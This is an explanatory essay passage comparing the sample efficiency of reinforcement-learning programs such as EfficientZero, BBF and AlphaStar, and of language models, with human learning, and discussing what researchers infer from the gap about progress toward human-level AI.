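PPO learns no model of the game and can make little use of old games. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed how much an algorithm can gain by learning a model and reusing old games. Their program, EfficientZero, plays Atari games from the images on the screen. One neural network condenses the screen into a list of numbers, called a state. Another takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. Before each real move, EfficientZero uses these predictions to search through imagined sequences of actions, concentrating on the promising ones, and counts how often it tried each first action. The policy then learns to match those counts, which gives the next search a better starting point.

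MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, worked in much the same way as EfficientZero but needed far more play. It learned its model only from rewards and its own estimates of good moves and positions, which is very little feedback per step. Ye and colleagues also trained the model to predict a next state that matches the one computed from the real next screen, which supplies hundreds of numbers to learn from. They had the model predict the total reward over several steps, because it is easier to predict that a player will miss the ball than exactly when. To get around the stale data that had troubled OpenAI, EfficientZero keeps only the first few rewards from old play, then redoes the search from that point with its current policy.

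On the usual scale for Atari, random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100% after two hours of practice. After two hours of play per game, EfficientZero had a mean score of 194% and a median of 109%. When it wasn't trained to match predicted states to real ones, the median fell to 34%. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, needed 500 times as much play to do about as well. The mean overstates EfficientZero's typical performance. It scored over 1,400% in Breakout, but only 97 points in Private Eye, where the human tester scored 69,571. It beat the tester in 14 of the 26 games.

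gwern (2021), in *EfficientZero*, pointed out that the program had done this without the lifetime of other games and tasks that a person brings. Vanessa Kosoy, replying there, called poor sample efficiency one of the strongest arguments that deep learning would not be enough for human-level AI, and took the result as significant evidence the other way. The main catch, according to gwern, was that such tests usually leave out the games that are hardest to explore, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Another commenter asked why nobody just tried the method on Dota 2.

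The same discussion includes a more direct comparison with PPO. From a graph in a DeepMind paper on games with computer-generated levels, gwern estimated that a version of MuZero with similar improvements was more than 200 times as sample-efficient. John Schulman, one of PPO's creators, doubted that the number meant much, because the limited supply of levels was holding the scores down, but he agreed that MuZero was more sample-efficient. If a factor of 200 carried over to Dota 2, which nobody in the discussion had shown, Rerun's 7,400 years would shrink to 37. That is still 16 to 27 professional careers, but only about three times the hours a 20-year-old has been awake.

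### Results up to 2026

Later programs have improved on EfficientZero's scores, though not by much. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) refined the search and extended it to simulated robots. In *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), Kim, Sun and colleagues train a policy inside a learned model that can copy objects from one frame to the next instead of redrawing them, so that creatures don't vanish or multiply. BBF, a 2023 program that trains a large network intensively on stored play, doesn't learn a model to practise in, and neither does the method in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026).

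| Atari, after two hours of play | Year | Median | Mean of the middle half of scores | Games above the human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 109.0% | – | 14 of 26 |
| BBF | 2023 | 91.7% | 104.5% | 12 of 26 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 128.6% | – | 15 of 26 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | – | 109.2% | – |
| *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* | 2026 | 104.5% | 107.0% | 14 of 26 |

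BBF's place in the table suggests that a model of the game is not essential. Unlike PPO, all these programs learn repeatedly from old play, so a large part of OpenAI Five's need for data probably came from its algorithm. But the failures have persisted, and EfficientZero V2 scored only 100 points in Private Eye.

Craftax-classic, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights off enemies, is a harder test. After a million steps of play, the program in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* (Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) earned 67.4% of the maximum reward, the first to beat human experts' average of 65.0%. Kim and colleagues raised this to 72.5%. On a second measure, which gives more weight to rare achievements, their program scored 35.6% and the experts 50.5%. Its model predicted the whole next screen correctly only 51% of the time,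 and 38% of the time when a creature was nearby. A model of Dota 2 would have to predict ten heroes, five of them controlled by an opponent.

PPO is still used where simulating play takes little compute. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes a PPO program that trained on Craftax-classic for 100 billion steps, with diminishing returns from around 10 billion. Ten billion steps is 10,000 times the million that Kim and colleagues used. The ratio overstates the difference in sample efficiency, because the PPO program became the better player and received the game state directly instead of as images.

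Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, tracked the longer trend, using published training curves to find how much play each algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. On Atari, the best sample efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the target score. For simulated robots controlled from images, it doubled every 4 to 9 months. Meanwhile, the amount of play per game in the most ambitious Atari projects grew 450-fold, so researchers were using far more data even as they developed more efficient algorithms.

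At the Atari rate, closing the 500-fold gap between Rerun and the waking life of a 20-year-old would take about nine doublings, or 7.5 to 13.5 years. It would be unwise to rely on this projection. Dorner notes that if the trend in one robot task continued, programs would be learning from a single sample within six and a half years. Some of the progress also came from a change in researchers' priorities. They made one existing algorithm more than ten times as efficient just by retuning it for scarce data.

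### Do imagined games count?

Steven Byrnes, who studies what the brain's algorithms might mean for AI safety, thinks results like EfficientZero's are weaker evidence about people and machines than they seem. If someone learned the rules of chess from 15 minutes with a chess program, then spent 8,000 years playing against themselves in their head, it would be strange to say they had mastered chess in 15 minutes. Likewise, if DeepMind's AlphaZero could have learned the rules from 100 real games and imagined the other 40 million, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about it.

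The analogy overlooks that EfficientZero alternates between real and imagined play, so the real game keeps exposing mistakes in its model. But the main answer is that only real samples are scarce. A real attempt can break a robot or harm a patient, while an imagined one uses only computation. An algorithm that can imagine thousands of years of games has an advantage over people if they can't.

Byrnes largely accepts this for anyone who wants to solve a problem with little data. But he is interested in what sample efficiency reveals about how brains and programs differ, and for that purpose the imagined games matter. He adds that people mostly take in nothing new while replaying a game mentally, so human replay uses some of the same limited time. An opposing suggestion is that people may rehearse a great deal without noticing, in which case nobody knows the human total either.

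Measured sample efficiency can change drastically depending on what counts as experience. On simulated robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 predicts 32 future states per decision, while TD-MPC2, a rival program, predicts 9,216. The two scored about the same with the same amount of real experience. If predicted states counted too, TD-MPC2 would look nearly 300 times less efficient.

Real samples weren't scarce for OpenAI Five, since its games already ran in a simulator. Replacing most of them with imagined games would have improved its measured sample efficiency, but might have required more computation overall. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) illustrate this trade-off in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. They combined five BBF networks and raised the average of the middle half of Atari scores from 84% to 96%, using about eight times the computation.

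### Language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in huge amounts of text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, although it would be 50,000-fold for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the low end of that range.

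One reply is that larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is much larger than any current model. Patel tests this with a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to language models in 2022, in their work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from experiments and found that α is about 0.34 and β is about 0.28.

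For a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N × D, the error is lowest when

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At that point the parameter term, A/N^α, is 0.28 ÷ 0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, B/D^β. In an infinitely large model the parameter term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total error, which allows D to fall by a factor of

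1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. Either way, it makes little impression on a gap of 50,000.

The calculation extrapolates a fit for language models far beyond any tested size, and the fit does not describe RL, so we can't use it to estimate how much less Dota a bigger OpenAI Five would have needed. It also assumes that the original model was the best size for the computation used to train it. Companies often train smaller models on more text because small models cost less to run. If that made the parameter term three times the data term, the same algebra would allow a much larger saving, about 140-fold, but most of the gap would remain.

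Knoche's *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) argues that most of the apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. A child learns words while also seeing, hearing and touching things, and Knoche estimates that by age 12 the eyes alone have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a large text collection contains. Patel converts a person's sensory experience into tokens and gets only tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, far fewer than a language model is trained on. The disagreement suggests that the conversion from sight to text is too uncertain to settle much about the gap.

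Knoche's point about incentives is stronger, and resembles OpenAI's defence that play was cheap. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on the same amount of new text, but developers have usually found new text cheaper. In another experiment that Knoche describes, researchers had a model write variations on its own training documents. This achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have brought. Knoche expects most further savings in data to require extra computation.

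Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier made a similar case about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly 1,000 times his estimate for a 20-year-old. But the 20-year-old had also seen an enormous amount of what is effectively video, and had a brain about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3. Kokotajlo thought people were probably still more sample-efficient, but perhaps only mildly, and mainly because their brains are larger. A critic objected that counting all of a person's experience means also counting everything they learned from it, such as how to walk around a room. Kokotajlo replied that nobody knew how a brain-sized network trained on a human's mix of data would do, because nobody had trained one. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it isn't evidence that the gap is small.

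The same discussion produced a useful distinction between the data a model needs for training and the data it needs for a new task afterwards. GPT-3 needed far more text in training than any person needs, yet it could often pick up a new text task from a few examples. According to Knoche, the best current models can often pick up a new notation from a single example, use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, and follow the conventions of a codebase within a session.

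Patel answers that adding a skill through further training remains very expensive. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language with far fewer teachers. In the RL stage, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, where a student would try it once or twice. Knoche agrees that this kind of RL has no learned model of its environment to practise in, which makes it closer to OpenAI Five than to EfficientZero.

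### What people infer from a gap

Byrnes infers that much better learning algorithms remain to be found. He guesses that one gaming GPU could train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person, though he bases this mainly on his view of what the brain computes and only partly on sample efficiency. Yarrow Bouchard infers instead that human-level AI is not close, because nobody knows how to make deep learning as data-efficient as people. Bouchard thinks it is very unlikely to arrive within five to ten years and declines to guess beyond that.

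One of Bouchard's main examples is AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Bouchard says it then played against itself for 60,000 years, at least 1,000 times as long as a professional could have played by using every waking hour since birth.

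Knoche gives 13,300 years instead, which fits DeepMind's paper much better. The paper does not state a total, but it describes 12 learners that trained for 44 days, each processing about 50,000 steps a second. They used each step twice, so about 25,000 a second were new, and a step lasted 0.369 seconds on average:

12 × 25,000 × 0.369 s × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 s ≈ 13,300 years.

Even if every step had been new, the total would have been under 27,000 years. The correction barely weakens Bouchard's argument, though, since 13,300 years is still about 1,000 times the waking life of a 20-year-old. Each learner's share was about 1,100 years, or about 80 times that waking life. Bouchard also attributes AlphaStar's need for human games to an unsolved problem in planning over long periods. OpenAI Five is a counterexample to that claim, since it learned a long strategy game from random parameters.

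The two inferences are compatible, as Byrnes has said. A much better algorithm could exist, and someone could find it next year or only after decades. The size of the gap doesn't indicate which is more likely. EfficientZero partly supports Byrnes, because it showed that a large improvement over standard methods was possible. But the data-efficient methods have tended to use more computation per sample, which fits poorly with the idea that one gaming GPU would be enough. Kim and colleagues trained their Craftax program on a single gaming GPU in 48 hours, but only to play one small game. Knoche thinks training a human-level AI would probably take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer GPU.

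Very capable AI may not need human-level data efficiency, which is a separate problem for Bouchard's forecast. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five became excellent players without it. Knoche argues that even a permanent 100-fold gap would not stop AI from rapidly automating jobs. According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, though it is unclear whether that can work. The quick adaptation Knoche describes is also hard to reconcile with Bouchard's claim that language models have made no progress on generalization, although it doesn't show that they learn as efficiently as people.

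The gap should matter more where there is no simulator that is easy to run and no automatic way to check an answer. As a test for such cases, Byrnes proposes giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, then 30 hours of driving, and seeing whether it can drive as well as a person. He says no existing algorithm could. Knoche estimates about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive that well from roughly two years of varied driving. If that means two full years of driving time, it is still almost 600 times the practice in Byrnes's test.
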